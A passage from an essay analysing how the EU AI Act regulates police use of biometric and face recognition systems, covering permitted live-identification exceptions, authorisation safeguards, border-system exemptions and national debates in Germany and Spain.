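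The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Containing the canary in the AI coalmine* concluded that the 2021 proposal banned almost no police use of biometrics. The proposal let police identify people in recorded footage and let governments install the equipment for live identification. The institute was not surprised, because its research suggested that this approach matched public expectations.

The final law allows police to use live biometric identification for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in sixteen kinds of serious crime, such as murder and rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The 2021 proposal set that limit at three years and used a longer list of crimes.

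A country must first pass a law permitting such use. The police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start immediately but must request authorisation within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the particular people they are looking for.

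There is a serious case for these exceptions. Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules* reported that the Commission, in a draft of its proposal, acknowledged the value of face recognition in finding missing children and terrorists. In such cases a few hours can matter, and an officer at a station can't memorise hundreds of faces. London's police, who are not bound by the Act, attributed 962 arrests to live face recognition in the year of the ten false alerts. They scanned over 3,000 people for each arrest, and nobody can say how many of the suspects they would have found anyway. Still, a complete ban would make some missing people and suspects harder to find, and Jaume-Palasí doesn't address this.

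The exceptions also weaken the protection she would want. To find one missing child, a camera must scan the face of everyone who passes. The Act bans police from using live identification but doesn't ban the sale or installation of the equipment, so a city could build the network for a permitted search and keep it. The police couldn't lawfully use it for new purposes without a change in EU law, which is a safeguard against the pattern she describes, but only as long as future lawmakers leave the list of exceptions alone.

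### Recordings, borders and phones

The Act gives police more freedom to identify people after the event, by comparing a face from security footage with stored photographs. They need authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person, and can request it up to 48 hours after starting. They don't need it to make a first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

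Someone who fears state surveillance may see little difference between live and later identification, because footage of a demonstration can reveal who attended whether the police search it immediately or a week later. The requirement of a link to a crime should protect peaceful demonstrators, but how well it does so will depend on the authority that checks it. Like the other high-risk duties, these rules do not yet apply under the Commission's timetable.

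The Act addresses some of Jaume-Palasí's other concerns more directly. It bans software that uses biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, although police may still sort lawfully acquired images in some circumstances. It also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. For remote identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which brings back a little of the context that the software lacks. But governments may waive this check in policing, migration and border control, the fields that worry her most, if they consider it disproportionate.

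The biometric part of the Act's high-risk list excludes software used only to verify that people are who they claim to be, so phone unlocking and most payment checks bring no high-risk duties under it. The GDPR still applies to them. This distinction is sensible if the main danger is mass tracking, but Jaume-Palasí also objects to people getting used to biometrics in daily life, or at least to EU rules encouraging it, and the Act does nothing about that.

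Police checks against the CIR are harder to classify. They count as identification because the system searches many records. But the Act's strictest biometric rules concern remote identification, which happens without the person's active involvement. Someone who puts a finger on an officer's scanner is probably actively involved in the law's sense, even if unwillingly. A separate entry on the high-risk list covers identifying people in migration and border control, but an ordinary police check inside a country may fall under neither that entry nor the rules on remote identification.

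The EU has also given its own large border, asylum and justice systems more time to comply. Under the 2024 text, AI components of these systems that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030, although the bans already apply to them. The 2021 proposal would have exempted existing components unless a later change in the law significantly altered their design. For Jaume-Palasí, who worries more about states than companies, this extra time is one of the Act's clearest gaps. Another is the exemption for systems that governments use exclusively for national security.

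Much now depends on national laws. Germany's data protection authorities objected in September 2024 to police using face recognition without a specific legal basis, according to Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT's role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify*. A September 2026 report presented on the EU rights agency's page *Data protection, privacy and new technologies* found that police in a growing number of member states use remote identification or are considering it. The agency accepts that remote identification can protect people from crime but wants comprehensive laws with defined purposes. Anido (2026) brought the warning to Spanish readers in *¿Hasta dónde puede mirar la Policía?*. Spain was already preparing a law on AI governance, and the head of its data protection authority, Lorenzo Cotino, expected face recognition to arrive in the country's public spaces.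 In El HuffPost's *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'* (2026), he called for guarantees and worried that the bill did not give his authority enough of a role.
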